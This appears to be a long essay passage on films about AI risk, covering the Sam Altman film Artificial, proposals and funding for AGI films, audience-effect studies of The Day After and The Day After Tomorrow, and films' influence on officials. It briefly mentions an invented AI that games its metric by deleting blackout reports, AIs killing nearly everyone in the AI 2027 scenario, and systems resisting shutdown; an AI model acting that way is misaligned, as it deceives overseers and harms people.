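Amazon MGM Studios backed *Artificial*, Luca Guadagnino's $40 million film about Sam Altman. In February 2026, Amazon signed a partnership with OpenAI that included a $50 billion investment. In June, the studio dropped the almost finished film, and Knapp (2026), in *Amazon MGM Drops Luca Guadagnino’s Nearly Completed Sam Altman Movie*, reported that it was being offered to other studios. Netflix and Focus, which had distributed *The AI Doc*, were among those that declined, according to Loving (2026), in *Neon in Talks to Rescue Luca Guadagnino's Sam Altman Biopic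 'Artificial'*. Neon, an independent distributor, bought the worldwide rights on 30 June. The film opened at the New York Film Festival in the autumn and reaches cinemas at Christmas.

Bogen (2026), in *We saw ‘Artificial’ before everyone else*, states as fact that Amazon shelved the film because of its business with OpenAI. Coyle (2026), in *OpenAI film 'Artificial,' dropped by Amazon, finds a new home with Neon*, quotes Amazon as saying only that the film would "be better served" by a different studio. Bogen's explanation is plausible given the timing and the film's cost, which was less than a thousandth of what Amazon was investing in OpenAI. But several companies without an investment of that size also turned the film down, so all of them, including Amazon, may have seen a legal or commercial risk.

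Whatever the reason, the case shows how much power a distributor has. Amazon didn't need to change the script, because it could decide whether to release the film at all. Neon's purchase shows that a finished film with a famous cast can find another buyer, but a less prominent film might not.

According to Bogen, the film portrays Altman as a schemer and Sutskever as the hero, who struggles almost alone to stop a dangerous tide. It presents AI as an extension of its makers' ambition, pursuing objectives without hesitation or compassion. This AI is fairly close to the machine in the airport example, but in Bogen's account its coldness comes from the executives. A viewer could reasonably conclude that kinder executives would build safe AI.

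Altman told CNBC that the trailer for *Artificial* "looks like an awful movie" (Sottile, *Hollywood turns on big tech*, 2026), but he is hardly neutral and was talking only about the trailer. Zacharek found the film both exhilarating and despairing in *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future* (2026).

The real events could teach viewers something important about AI without explaining how it works. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, but staff and investors objected, and he was back within five days. Viewers who understand why would learn that a formal safeguard can fail when too many people have a stake in going ahead.

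### Whether the villain replaces the idea

*Artificial* is one of four films about technology leaders that arrived within a few months of each other. Siegler (2026), in *Tech CEOs*, joked that the season's horror villains would be Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg and Elizabeth Holmes, who ran the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos. Zeitchik (2026), in *How ‘You Can See Everything’ Exacts Hollywood’s Revenge on Big Tech*, sees storytellers getting back at engineers. Pandey (2026), in *Silicon Valley's horror shows*, finds that Hollywood is portraying these leaders more darkly.

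Chow warned in *Time* that such films could hurt the industry or backfire on Hollywood, but this is untested because *Artificial* has not yet reached ordinary cinemas. *Artificial* is the only one of the four films that is mainly about AI. *The Social Reckoning*, by Aaron Sorkin, returns to Facebook, *You Can See Everything* is about Holmes, and *Musk* is a documentary about a man with several other companies. If these films turn people against technology billionaires, they may affect support for AI companies without changing what anyone believes about AI.

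A villain is most misleading in a film about a problem that can arise without anyone being wicked, such as misalignment. An honest and careful company could still train a system on a measurement that stands in for its real goal, as the power company in the earlier example did. If the film makes the head of that company a liar, the audience has a simpler explanation for the blackout and may stop looking for another. They will probably want to replace him, even though his successor would inherit the same system.

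Other ideas are largely about the villains. A film that warns that a few executives are gaining too much power, or cutting corners on safety to beat their rivals, has to include those executives. Even then, it helps to show what rewards them for behaving badly. If a decent character takes the same job and makes the same decision, viewers will learn that the pressure matters more than the personality.

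Filmmakers could test which of the two lessons a film conveys by asking a preview audience whether the danger would remain if an honest person ran the company. For a film about misalignment, the answer should be yes.

### Proposals for a blockbuster

*Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a film in which artificial general intelligence slowly leads to humanity's destruction. Its author argues that articles about instrumental convergence will never persuade the public, and that frightening people may be the only way to get meaningful laws.

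The design has some good features. The story would begin in mid-2025, with flawed chatbots and a public busy with other news. Progress would build very gradually, and the world would end only in the last few minutes, to give viewers a feel for exponential growth. The disaster would need as few technical leaps as possible, with no Terminator or HAL. The author hopes for protests, mandatory testing before companies release their systems, and talks between the United States and China.

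But the post also asks for a film that shows "empirical" evidence of how AI led to disaster, which a film can't do because a writer made up the events. It would be a deliberate use of what Yudkowsky calls fictional evidence. The precedents are also weaker than the post suggests. It credits *Slaughterbots* with leading to regulation, but more than four years after the premiere, Russell wrote that efforts to ban autonomous weapons were at a standstill. The author also admits to not having kept up with what AI safety specialists currently want, which is a serious gap in a plan to frighten millions of people into demanding it.

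Several commenters suggested ways to improve the plot. One proposed a story that keeps returning to an earlier moment, so the characters can try technical research, then politics, then something else, and fail in different ways. This would be a good answer to the complaint that a film shows only one path, but if every attempt fails, the film makes doom look certain. Another commenter pointed out that the AI doesn't have to be evil, and that an AI trying to do what it was told might be scarier.

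Funding is another problem. A commenter had heard that all work on AI alignment had a budget of about $150 million. If that is roughly right, a film as expensive as *Artificial* would take more than a quarter of it, and a blockbuster would cost more. Someone else replied that Hollywood was the obvious source of funds and that at least two films about misalignment were already in production. But filmmakers who take a studio's money give up control, since the studio can ask for changes such as restoring a robot they had left out.

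One commenter on a separate proposal for a documentary liked the idea but thought a misleading documentary would do slightly more harm than good and is easy to make. The commenter particularly worried that film-makers would blur faked videos and global catastrophes into a single threat. The team answered that their film would cover both smaller and larger risks but keep them distinct. They planned to start with jobs, which people already worry about, and then show that the same AI abilities could help terrorists make a bioweapon. This seems a fair way to hold an audience's attention, as long as viewers can tell which of the two worries the film-makers more.

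### Contests, funds and who pays

Smaller sums can pay for short films. The six prizes in the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* contest came to $70,000, and *Artificial* cost about 570 times as much. A prize gives the funder less control than a commission. The institute could write a brief and choose the winners, but the artists had already made their decisions, at their own expense, before it judged the entries. A funder who commissions a film can read the script and correct it or interfere with it.

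Some funding goes to hopeful stories. An earlier Future of Life Institute contest, which ended in 2022, asked for appealing and plausible accounts of a 2045 in which artificial general intelligence already existed. In 2025, Google and the talent company Range Media Partners started AI on Screen, a programme that commissions short films about people and AI that are meant to be less bleak than the usual story.

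Thickstun arrived at the Stanford workshop wanting more stories like these. Then someone told him that writers who simply produce optimistic stories about technology can feel like shills for the companies that build it. The remark stopped him "dead," and he came to think that forcing a story to be hopeful turns it into propaganda. Barthes would prefer truthful stories, in which technology is good and bad because people are.

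The same test applies to frightening films. Google sells AI and benefits if people feel relaxed about it, while the Future of Life Institute campaigns against large-scale risks from AI and benefits, in a different sense, if people worry. The Institute paid for *Slaughterbots*, ran both contests and gave money to Harris's centre. Its endowment was about $666 million in 2021, so it could afford to do much more. When a few organisations pay for most films with a deliberate message, film-makers will tend to propose what those organisations already believe, though this doesn't show that either funder's films are inaccurate. Films could name their funder on screen at no cost, and a funder could also give a prize for the best film that disagrees with it.

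### Choosing a form

| Form | Budget | Who controls the content | Audience | Room for explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned short (*Slaughterbots*) | Small enough for one charity | The expert and the funder | Millions online, plus diplomats at one meeting | One mechanism and a closing speech |
| Contest short (*Writing Doom*) | A prize of $20,000 | The artist, within a brief | About 500,000 views | Plenty, if the characters have a reason to discuss the idea |
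| Documentary (*The AI Doc*) | Usually well below a studio drama | The directors, who need people to agree to interviews | Perhaps 110,000 in cinemas, and more at home | Almost two hours, with narration and captions |
| Drama with stars (*Artificial*) | $40 million | The director and producers, if a distributor will release it | Unknown until Christmas | Only what the characters might plausibly say |
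| Blockbuster about AGI | Probably far more than $40 million | The studio and its investors | Tens of millions, if it succeeds | Very little without slowing the plot |

Experts have the most control over short films, which are the cheapest form and have also had one of the largest audiences. That reach is partly luck, because most short films get far fewer than a million views, and people tend to remember the few that get more. A big drama can count on advertising and newspaper coverage even if it is bad.

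An organisation that can't influence a big film can still make use of it. Many people who see *Artificial* at Christmas will look up what really happened at OpenAI. For a tiny fraction of $40 million, someone could have a ten-minute video ready that separates the real events from the invented ones and explains why an AI could be dangerous even if everyone in the boardroom had behaved well.

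## Measuring what a released film did to its audience

Suppose that when *Artificial* reaches cinemas at Christmas, a pollster asks people leaving the film whether they worry about AI, and 75% say yes, compared with 55% of people who haven't seen it. The film may not have caused any of the difference, because people who choose to see a drama about OpenAI were probably more worried about AI to begin with. People who didn't see the film may also have seen the trailer or read about Amazon dropping it, so the publicity could have changed their views too.

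A survey before the release would show how different the two groups already were. Suppose it finds this:

| Worried about AI | Before release | After release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who saw the film | 70% | 75% | 5 points |
| People who didn't | 50% | 55% | 5 points |

Worry rose by 5 points among both viewers and non-viewers, so watching the film seems to have added nothing. The rise could have come from the film's publicity or from an unrelated accident involving AI, and we can't tell which from these surveys. Comparing viewers only with their own earlier answers would put the film's effect at 5 points. Comparing the two groups only after the release would put it at 20, because viewers were already 15 points more worried beforehand.

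### *The Day After* and nuclear war

Researchers faced all these difficulties with *The Day After*, ABC's television drama about a nuclear attack on the United States, broadcast on 20 November 1983. Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! it's Only a Movie!*, puts the film's audience at about 100 million, or 62% of the households watching television at the time. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons held viewing parties to recruit members, while conservatives warned that the film would cause public hysteria. The dispute attracted viewers, and the audience was tens of millions larger than expected.

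Researchers telephoned random samples of Americans before and after *The Day After* on the evening it was broadcast. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports that views on armaments and nuclear war hardly changed. Support for President Reagan rose, even though many people had expected the film to undermine his nuclear policies.

Other researchers got similar results. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed dozens of studies of the film, including some with national, local and classroom samples. More than a dozen reports found no effect on which nuclear policies people preferred. This isn't very surprising, because about 77% of Americans already supported a freeze by both superpowers, and the film was about the effects of a nuclear war rather than how to prevent one.

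The film and its publicity led people to spend more time thinking about nuclear war for a few weeks. People also became more pessimistic about food, medical care and their own chances of survival in such a war. Some contacted anti-nuclear groups, mostly for information.

Many people understood the film's message without accepting it. A television news programme followed two families, one in favour of nuclear deterrence and one in favour of disarmament. Both saw the film as an argument against deterrence, but the pro-deterrence family called it propaganda, while the other called it a slap in the face to complacent people. Two families are only an illustration, but a survey measuring only agreement with the film would not have shown that both had understood it.

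Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found larger effects than most studies. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and the same people again afterwards. After the broadcast, people rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war lower, had less desire to survive one and felt less able to help prevent one. Many of these changes appeared in non-viewers as well as viewers. Yet people were also more likely to say they intended to act against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film.

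This conflicts with Fiske's review, which reports no effect on whether people thought they could influence nuclear policy. The timing of the surveys may explain part of the difference. People surveyed by phone on the evening of the broadcast had already been through weeks of publicity, so their first answers included any change it had caused. The household survey began earlier and would have picked up more of that change. Asking the first questions just before people watch a film helps measure the effect of watching it, but measuring the effect of the whole event requires a survey that starts before the publicity.

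But the longer the gap between surveys, the more other events can affect people's answers. Powell, in a University of Chicago thesis, notes that Americans' expectations of nuclear war peaked in 1982 and were already falling when *The Day After* appeared. Someone who compared a poll from 1982 with one from 1984 could easily conclude that the film had lowered those expectations.

The volume of public reaction is an even worse guide. The Christian Science Monitor's *Citizens, scientists, US officials respond to 'The Day After'* reports that ABC received 1,075 calls straight after the broadcast, of which 662 supported the film and 393 were negative. That is about one call for every 93,000 viewers, and the callers were self-selected. Overpeck found that many news stories about the reaction began with distraught viewers, even when they described just as many calm ones later. The helplines for upset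 viewers received few calls.

### *The Day After Tomorrow* in three countries

In the disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming shuts down an ocean current in the North Atlantic. Within days, a tidal wave drowns Manhattan and much of the northern hemisphere enters an ice age. Scientists took the possibility of a shutdown seriously, but the ice age and the speed of the changes were wrong or extremely unlikely. The film is a useful comparison for dramas about AI because it starts from a real concern about the future and greatly exaggerates how it would happen.

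The most favourable results come from Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies how the public thinks about climate change. His article *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) describes two national surveys of Americans, one a week before the film's release and the other about four weeks later. The second included extra viewers so that he could compare them with non-viewers. In a later article, *The Day After Tomorrow*, he reports that 83% of viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. Viewers were also more likely to support climate policies and to say they would change their own behaviour. According to Sierra Club's *Lights, Camera, Climate*, they were more likely than non-viewers to expect their next car to be fuel-efficient.

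Leiserowitz adjusted for demographic and political differences between viewers and non-viewers, and concludes that a film can have a social impact "at scale. Period." That is too confident, because two people of the same age, income and party can still differ in how much they care about the climate, and the one who cares more may be more likely to see the film. Even if the film caused the whole 11-point difference, only about 10% of Americans saw it, so it would have raised concern across the country by about one percentage point. That is still a lot of people for one film, but a national poll could easily miss a change that small.

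British and German researchers questioned the same people on their way into and out of the cinema, instead of comparing viewers with non-viewers. *Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 301 people at a cinema in Norwich. *Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004) matched before and after questionnaires from 1,118 people in six German cities. Neither study had a comparison group, as Reusswig and colleagues acknowledge. But little else can change someone's mind about the climate in the two hours between questionnaires, so the film is the most likely cause of most of the differences.

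| Question | Place | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about climate change, from 1 to 5 | Norwich | 4.20 | 4.39 |
| Likelihood of experiencing climate change in one's own lifetime, from 1 to 8 | Norwich | 5.55 | 5.32 |
| Climate change is very probable | Germany | 41.8% | 25.7% |
| Climate change is extremely dangerous for Germany | Germany | 22.4% | 32.4% |
| Humans alone are responsible for climate change | Germany | 48.3% | 43.7% |
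| Humanity can still hold climate change back, at least partly | Germany | 44.7% | 55.1% |
| Research is so uncertain that we should wait before acting | Germany | 24.7% | 20.2% |

In both countries, the film made people more alarmed in some ways while making climate change seem less likely. Concern in Norwich rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and 61% of people gave the same answer before and after the film. In Germany, more than half of those who had called climate change very probable gave a less certain answer afterwards. Most of them moved only to "rather probable", and the share who thought it improbable rose by two or three percentage points.

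Reusswig and colleagues had expected the film to make climate change seem more probable. They speculate that many people arrived expecting slow warming, saw a sudden ice age instead, and decided that climate change was less likely if it looked like that. The survey question may also have contributed, because it was about the probability of "global climate change" but didn't describe it or give a date. Some people may have pictured gradual warming when they answered before the film and a frozen New York when they answered afterwards.

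Only about 10% of the Germans called the film pure fiction, and 79% thought it exaggerated but had a reliable scientific basis, so the results can't be explained by viewers dismissing it as nonsense. They suggest that an exaggerated film can make a real danger seem less probable even to people who think the film has some scientific basis, which matters for the dispute about whether *The Terminator* makes AI risk look ridiculous.

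But less certainty didn't make people less willing to act. When asked for the film's main message, 82% chose a call to save the climate, and about 10% chose the view that nothing could be done. More people thought climate change could still be held back, although the film doesn't show how. The film did not significantly change whether people found it hard to do anything about climate change themselves.

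### What viewers learned about the science

Some of the new knowledge was useful. When Reusswig and colleagues asked people for an example of something they had learned, 19% of the answers were about the role of ocean currents, which many viewers had never heard of. Another 8% were about how quickly the climate can change. In Norwich, 83% correctly identified fresh water flowing into the North Atlantic as the cause of the disaster in the film.

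But people also learned things that were wrong. American viewers were more likely than non-viewers to think that global warming could cause a new ice age. Leiserowitz presents this as evidence of the film's impact, which it probably is, but the belief is largely false. In Germany, the share who named cold spells among the most dangerous results of climate change rose by about 20 points. Fewer people chose droughts or the loss of species, which are not in the film.

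A British survey in *Science*, by Andrew Balmford and colleagues at Cambridge, found the same split between concern and understanding. They questioned some cinema-goers before the film and others after it. According to Inkstain's *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004), those who had seen it wanted to devote more of an imaginary $1,000 to reducing greenhouse gases, but understood the science less well. People give away imaginary money more freely than their own, so the first result is weak evidence of what they would really spend. The second is harder to explain as an attempt to please the researchers.

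The film didn't correct viewers' existing misunderstandings either, despite its scientific basis. When asked about the dangers of climate change, Germans most often chose the thinning of the ozone layer both before and after the film, though that is a separate problem with a different main cause.

### How long it lasted

About four weeks later, Reusswig and colleagues interviewed 101 of the Germans by telephone and matched their answers to their earlier ones. Of the 99 who answered the question all three times, 48 called climate change very probable before the film, 30 just after it and 33 on the telephone, which means most of the drop remained. But these people had been willing to give their phone numbers, so they may not represent the other thousand or so.

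The motivation to act seems to have faded faster. Straight after the film, 44% of the Norwich audience said they would try to do more about climate change than they already did. A month later, Lowe and colleagues held discussions with 11 of them, who mostly described their sense of urgency giving way to everyday life. One said he now recycled more, and another had wanted to do something but didn't know what. Eleven volunteers can't show how common this was, but something similar happened after *The Day After*, when people thought more about nuclear war for only a few weeks.

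The American figures don't show whether the film's effect lasted. Leiserowitz planned three national surveys, according to a summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, and he later wrote that the last took place four months after the release. That survey should provide better evidence, but his later article gives no results from it.

People's searches for information roughly show when their interest is highest. Hart and Leiserowitz tracked visits to six websites about global warming and found that traffic was higher from 10 days before the film's release until 19 days after it. Two of the organisations put up special pages about the film only on the day it opened, so they missed the first week of extra visitors. If *Artificial* follows the same pattern, a video explaining the real events should be out by about 15 December.

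### A test for a story about AI

The makers of a film about AI can avoid many of these problems by testing it before its release instead of relying on view counts. In a test, they can decide at random who watches the film, so that the people who do are no more interested in AI, on average, than the people who don't.

In the invented film about the power company, an AI system improves its score by deleting reports of blackouts. To measure the film's effect, researchers could randomly assign people to three groups. One watches the film, another reads a plain article that makes the same points, and the last watches an unrelated film of the same length. The last group's answers show what people would have said anyway, and comparing the first two groups shows whether the drama adds anything to a clear explanation. The researchers should count everyone they assigned, including people who stop halfway,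 because dropping bored viewers would skew the results toward people who like the film.

The article and film must also contain the same information. If the article includes a probability and the film doesn't, any difference in the results could come from the probability. Someone who disagrees with the film's makers could check the two versions for mismatches before the test begins.

The most important questions are those that separate concern from understanding, because *The Day After Tomorrow* moved them in different directions.

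| What to measure | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Concern | How worried are you about advanced AI, from 0 to 10? |
| Understanding | Could an AI system cause a disaster without being conscious or hostile? |
| Applying the idea | A hospital rewards an AI system for shorter recorded waiting times. What could go wrong? |
| False lessons | Is an AI system safe as long as it hasn't become self-aware? |
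| Probability of the danger | Out of 100 possible futures, in how many does an AI system with a goal nobody intended kill more than 1,000 people by 2040? |
| Probability of the plot | In how many of them does this happen at a power company, as in the film? |
| Action | Should companies have to let independent testers examine such systems before using them? |

The two probability questions address a weakness in the German survey. Viewers who think the plot is silly but the danger is real can say so, instead of expressing both opinions with one answer. People who haven't seen the film can also answer the second question if its last four words are removed.

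It would also help to ask about unrelated dangers, such as asteroids. If an AI film makes people more worried about those, it may simply have made them more anxious in general. In Norwich, people came out of *The Day After Tomorrow* more worried about radioactive waste and the loss of species as well as the climate.

Another useful question is whether people think they can do anything. Howell, who studied the climate film *The Age of Stupid*, argues that people need to believe both that they can do something about a problem and that it is worth doing. The researchers could also offer everyone a real action to take at the end, such as following a link to more information or signing a letter, and count how many people take it.

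People shouldn't find out too early what the researchers hope to hear. In Norwich, the researchers said they came from the University of East Anglia and didn't mention their climate research centre. The German team introduced its survey as a climate survey from a climate institute, which may have encouraged people to sound concerned. A test of an AI film could mix its questions with others about health and the economy.

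The researchers should ask the same questions again about four weeks later. Since taking the first quiz can strengthen what people remember, half of each group could skip it and take only the later one.

### Testing a film that is already in cinemas

Researchers can still use random assignment after a film's release by offering free tickets to a random half of the people in a survey and later questioning both halves. Suppose 40% of those offered a ticket see the film, compared with 10% of the others, and the share who are worried is later 3 percentage points higher in the group offered tickets. The offer led an extra 30% of that group to watch, so watching raised the share who were worried among those extra viewers by about 3 ÷ 0.30, or 10 percentage points.

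This calculation assumes that the offer affects people's views only by getting them to watch. The comparison must include everyone who received an offer, because those who accepted it chose to watch, like any other audience. Both halves see the same advertisements and news, so the method measures the effect of watching and leaves out most of the effect of publicity.

The disadvantage is that most people don't respond to the offer, which makes the effect harder to detect. In this example, the difference between the two halves is only 30% of the effect on the people who went because of the ticket. The required sample grows with the inverse square of that difference, so the researchers need about 11 times as many people as they would if everyone in one half watched the film and nobody in the other did.

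### How many people a test needs

A test that is too small can easily make an effective film look useless. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it really exists, and accept a 5% chance of seeing an effect when there is none. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and 0.84 from the 80% power. With the average effects that Rahmani and colleagues found for stories in the field and in laboratories:

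| Expected effect | Calculation | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11, the field average | 15.7 ÷ 0.0121 | about 1,300 |
| 0.32, the laboratory average | 15.7 ÷ 0.1024 | about 150 |

A film-maker who plans for an effect as large as those measured in the laboratory will probably be disappointed by the smaller effect in the field. With 150 people per group, a test would have only about a 16% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11, so a null result would be very weak evidence that the film had no effect.

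Those figures come from comparing a film with an unrelated film. A film's advantage over a good article may be much smaller, and detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 6,300 people in each group. Few film-makers could afford a study that large, so they may have to settle for showing that the film is neither much better nor much worse than the article.

Understanding may be easier to test than concern. If 20% of people who saw the unrelated film know that a dangerous AI needn't be hostile, and the AI film raises this to 30%, about 290 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. An increase that small might still be disappointing for a film made solely to explain the idea.

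A test needs to recruit extra people because some will drop out. About a quarter of the Norwich audience never returned a second questionnaire, although it was due the same evening. At that rate, ending with 1,300 people in each group means starting with about 1,730 in each, or roughly 5,200 across three groups. If many more people drop out after the film than after the article, the remaining groups may not be comparable, however large they are.

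Asking everyone about their views a week or two before the film can save a lot of money. If people's first answers correlate with their later ones at 0.7, adjusting for the first answers cuts the number of people needed roughly in half, from 1,300 to about 660 per group. The early questions should be brief and mixed with others, so that people don't spend the film looking for the answers.

Before the test, film-makers should also write down which results they expect and in which direction. The grant summary for Leiserowitz's study predicted that *The Day After Tomorrow* would "measurably alter" how likely people thought the effects of climate change were. Either a rise or a fall would fit that prediction. The makers of the power-company film could predict that more viewers than article readers will explain what might go wrong at the hospital, and agree to change the script if fewer viewers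 do.

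## Officials, investors and AI models as audiences

A test with 1,300 people in each group can't measure a film's effect on a president, because there is only one president and nobody can rerun the same term without the film. Yet that one viewer may matter more than a full cinema audience. If a health minister is undecided about spending £1 billion on vaccines, a film that raises the chance of approval from 50% to 51% increases expected spending by £10 million. A misunderstanding also does more harm, because only the minister's advisers are likely to correct it before it becomes policy.

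The evidence for such cases usually comes from a memoir, an aide's account to a reporter, or timing, as when a leader watches a film one year and signs a directive the next. Politicians and aides like a good anecdote, so their accounts may be embellished. Timing proves little because leaders watch a lot of films, and we mostly hear about the ones followed by a relevant policy. Gizmodo's *Reagan Thought This 1983 Nuclear Apocalypse Movie Validated His Nuclear Policy* reports that President Reagan watched *The Adventures of Robin Hood* on the night ABC broadcast *The Day After*, but that film is not usually cited as an influence on his policies.

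### Reagan and *The Day After*

Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David on the morning of 10 October 1983, almost six weeks before the broadcast. The evidence of his reaction is unusually good because he wrote it down the same day. In his *Diary Entry* (1983), he called the film "very effective" and wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the country must do everything it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war.

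Ronald Reagan took in the destruction of an American city shown in The Day After, but he did not change his mind about how to prevent it. In his diary on 18 November 1983, he described the film as "anti-nuke" propaganda that his administration would "take over" as an argument for its existing policy. George Shultz, the secretary of state, tried to do this on ABC straight after the broadcast. He said the film showed that nuclear war was unacceptable, and that American policy had successfully rested on that fact for decades.

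Reagan later softened his tone towards the Soviet Union, and in 1987 he signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of nuclear missiles. He had reasons to do so apart from the film. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes how officials had earlier briefed him on the American nuclear war plan and on what a Soviet attack could do. In the diary entry where he called the film propaganda, he also described another briefing on the plan as "a most sobering experience".

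He also learned around then that Soviet leaders feared an American first strike. The Heritage Foundation's *"1983" and "The Brink" Review* quotes him as saying they were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. This is the clearest sign that his tone changed, and he gave Soviet fear as the reason. The film may have made him more receptive to the briefings, but there is no way to separate their effects.

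### Reagan and *WarGames*

Four months before he saw *The Day After*, Reagan watched *WarGames*. In the film, a teenager breaks into the computer of NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, and nearly starts a nuclear war. Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, uses interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library to reconstruct what happened after Reagan saw it.

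*WarGames* opened on 3 June 1983, and Reagan saw it at Camp David the following night. The next Wednesday, in a meeting about arms talks with his advisers and 16 members of Congress, he put down his notes and described the plot in detail. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think." A series of memos and studies followed, and 15 months later Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of telecommunications and computers.

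Reagan took from the film the idea that an outsider might get into a military computer by telephone, and this was accurate. The screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, had doubted it, so they asked Willis Ware, an engineer at the research organisation RAND. Ware had warned about the risks of networked computers in 1967 and had helped design software for the real NORAD computer. He told them that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends.

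Vessey could answer so quickly because a few specialists had worried about the problem for more than a decade. He gave the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official and former analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA), who knew Ware. Latham also knew that the NSA had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications systems, and reasoned that other countries could do the same to America. The film led the president to ask about a problem that his own experts already understood.

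This is the best-documented case, because Kaplan traces the question from the meeting to the directive. Even so, American agencies were buying computers rapidly in the early 1980s and would probably have needed a security policy eventually. The directive didn't last in its original form. It put the NSA, which the law barred from spying on Americans, in charge of securing private computers as well as the government's, and Congress passed a law to override it.

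*WarGames* also has a military computer that can't tell a simulated war from a real one, which is much closer to misalignment than a break-in is. The officials investigated the risk of a break-in. They had experts on intruders, but in 1983 they may not have had anyone responsible for studying how a computer could make that kind of mistake.

### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

The evidence that a film influenced Joe Biden is much weaker. Fortune (2023) reported that *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* "helped inspire" his October 2023 executive order on AI. The evidence is a remark by Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who watched the film with Biden at Camp David. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) quotes Reed as saying that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about." Reed was joking that the film had added to an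 existing worry, but within two days the joke was being reported as a cause of the order.

Biden had plenty of other sources. Boak and O'Brien describe months of meetings, including two discussions of AI with his Cabinet and two with his science advisers. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard that software could imitate a voice from three seconds of speech. Reed was developing the administration's AI strategy in the spring, before the film came out. According to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, he invited Tristan Harris, who later helped start *The AI Doc*, to the White House.

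The film's villain is the Entity, a sentient AI that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. This plot is a poor guide to how AI might become dangerous, but hardly anything in Biden's order depended on it. The order required leading developers to share safety test results with the government, and called for safety standards and guidance on labelling AI-generated content. Boak and O'Brien trace the labelling to Biden's concern about fake images and sounds. If the film made any difference, it probably made the subject feel more urgent. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* notes that soon after taking office in January 2025, President Trump ordered officials to end Biden's measures regulating advanced AI.

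### Hancock and *Contagion*

Matt Hancock, the British health secretary during the Covid pandemic, said on the radio in February 2021 that *Contagion*, a 2011 thriller about a deadly virus, had influenced his plans for vaccines, although he "wouldn't say that film is my primary source of advice". He said he had learned from the film that the most stressful moment comes after scientists have produced a vaccine, when people argue about who should get it first (Grafton-Green, 2021, *Matt Hancock tells LBC how film Contagion alerted him*). Hancock therefore insisted on ordering two doses for every adult, and asked clinicians early on for an order of priority so that it would be public before any vaccine arrived.

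In *Contagion*, officials allocate the vaccine by a lottery of birthdays. VICE's *UK Health Secretary Says ‘Contagion’ Helped Convince Him to Buy 100m Vaccine* says Hancock reportedly overruled advice to order 30 million doses and asked for 100 million.

The lesson was sound. The virus in *Contagion* kills 25% to 30% of the people who catch it, far more than Covid did, but a vaccine shortage would cause arguments in either case. Britain had given 9.8 million doses by the end of January 2021, which is consistent with good planning but doesn't show where the plan came from.

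ITV's *Covid* (2021) gives Hancock's account some support, reporting a former adviser's remark that Hancock kept referring to the end of *Contagion*. But Bush (2021), in *Contagion helped Matt Hancock out of trouble*, points out how convenient the story was. For most of 2020, Hancock had been one of the few ministers who expected science to deliver a vaccine. Saying so would have embarrassed his colleagues, including the prime minister, while crediting a film would embarrass no one. Bush thinks Hancock had no other safe answer, but he doesn't think the story is untrue.

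Kate Bingham, who chaired the government's Vaccine Taskforce, told the Science Museum Group that one reason for signing contracts in July and August was to give health service staff as much time as possible to prepare. Hancock could still have pushed for large orders because of the film, while Bingham signed them early for other reasons.

### When useful information survives

*Contagion* and *WarGames* both had help from people who knew the subject. PoliticsHome's *Matt Hancock Says 'Contagion' Film Helped Guide UK Coronavirus Vaccine Response* reports that leading pandemic experts at the World Health Organisation advised the makers of *Contagion*. Hancock remembered the film's vaccine shortage and the fight over who would be vaccinated first, and a minister could therefore rely on that part of the story without going far wrong.

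Reagan's case was different because he asked Vessey instead of relying on the film. If Lasker and Parkes had invented the open telephone line, Latham could have reported that no such line existed, and the Pentagon would have lost a week. An inaccurate film can do good as long as the viewer asks someone who knows the answer.

Officials who see a film about AI will find it hard to check its story with advisers, because nobody can yet check most claims about AI's future, and two good advisers may disagree completely. Advisers can answer narrower questions, such as whether any current system has resisted being shut down in a test, whether its developer would have to report that to the government, and who could order the company to switch it off. A film-maker who hopes that officials will watch should try to leave them with questions like these, and an AI safety group could have a page of answers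 ready by the release date.

Both cases are also successes, which is partly why people remember them. A minister would be much less likely to say publicly that a film had led them to make a bad decision.

### Vance and *AI 2027*

Vice-President JD Vance has said he read *AI 2027*. In a 2025 interview, the journalist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know, and wondered what would happen if America paused and China didn't.

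Vance's concern about China matches only part of the story in *AI 2027*. In the scenario, fear of China is the main argument for continuing to race, and continuing lets the AIs kill almost everyone. American officials had been raising the same concern about other technologies for years, so Vance didn't need the scenario to think of it. It is unclear how seriously he took the danger of racing. Some people in AI safety were still encouraged that he hadn't dismissed a pause outright.

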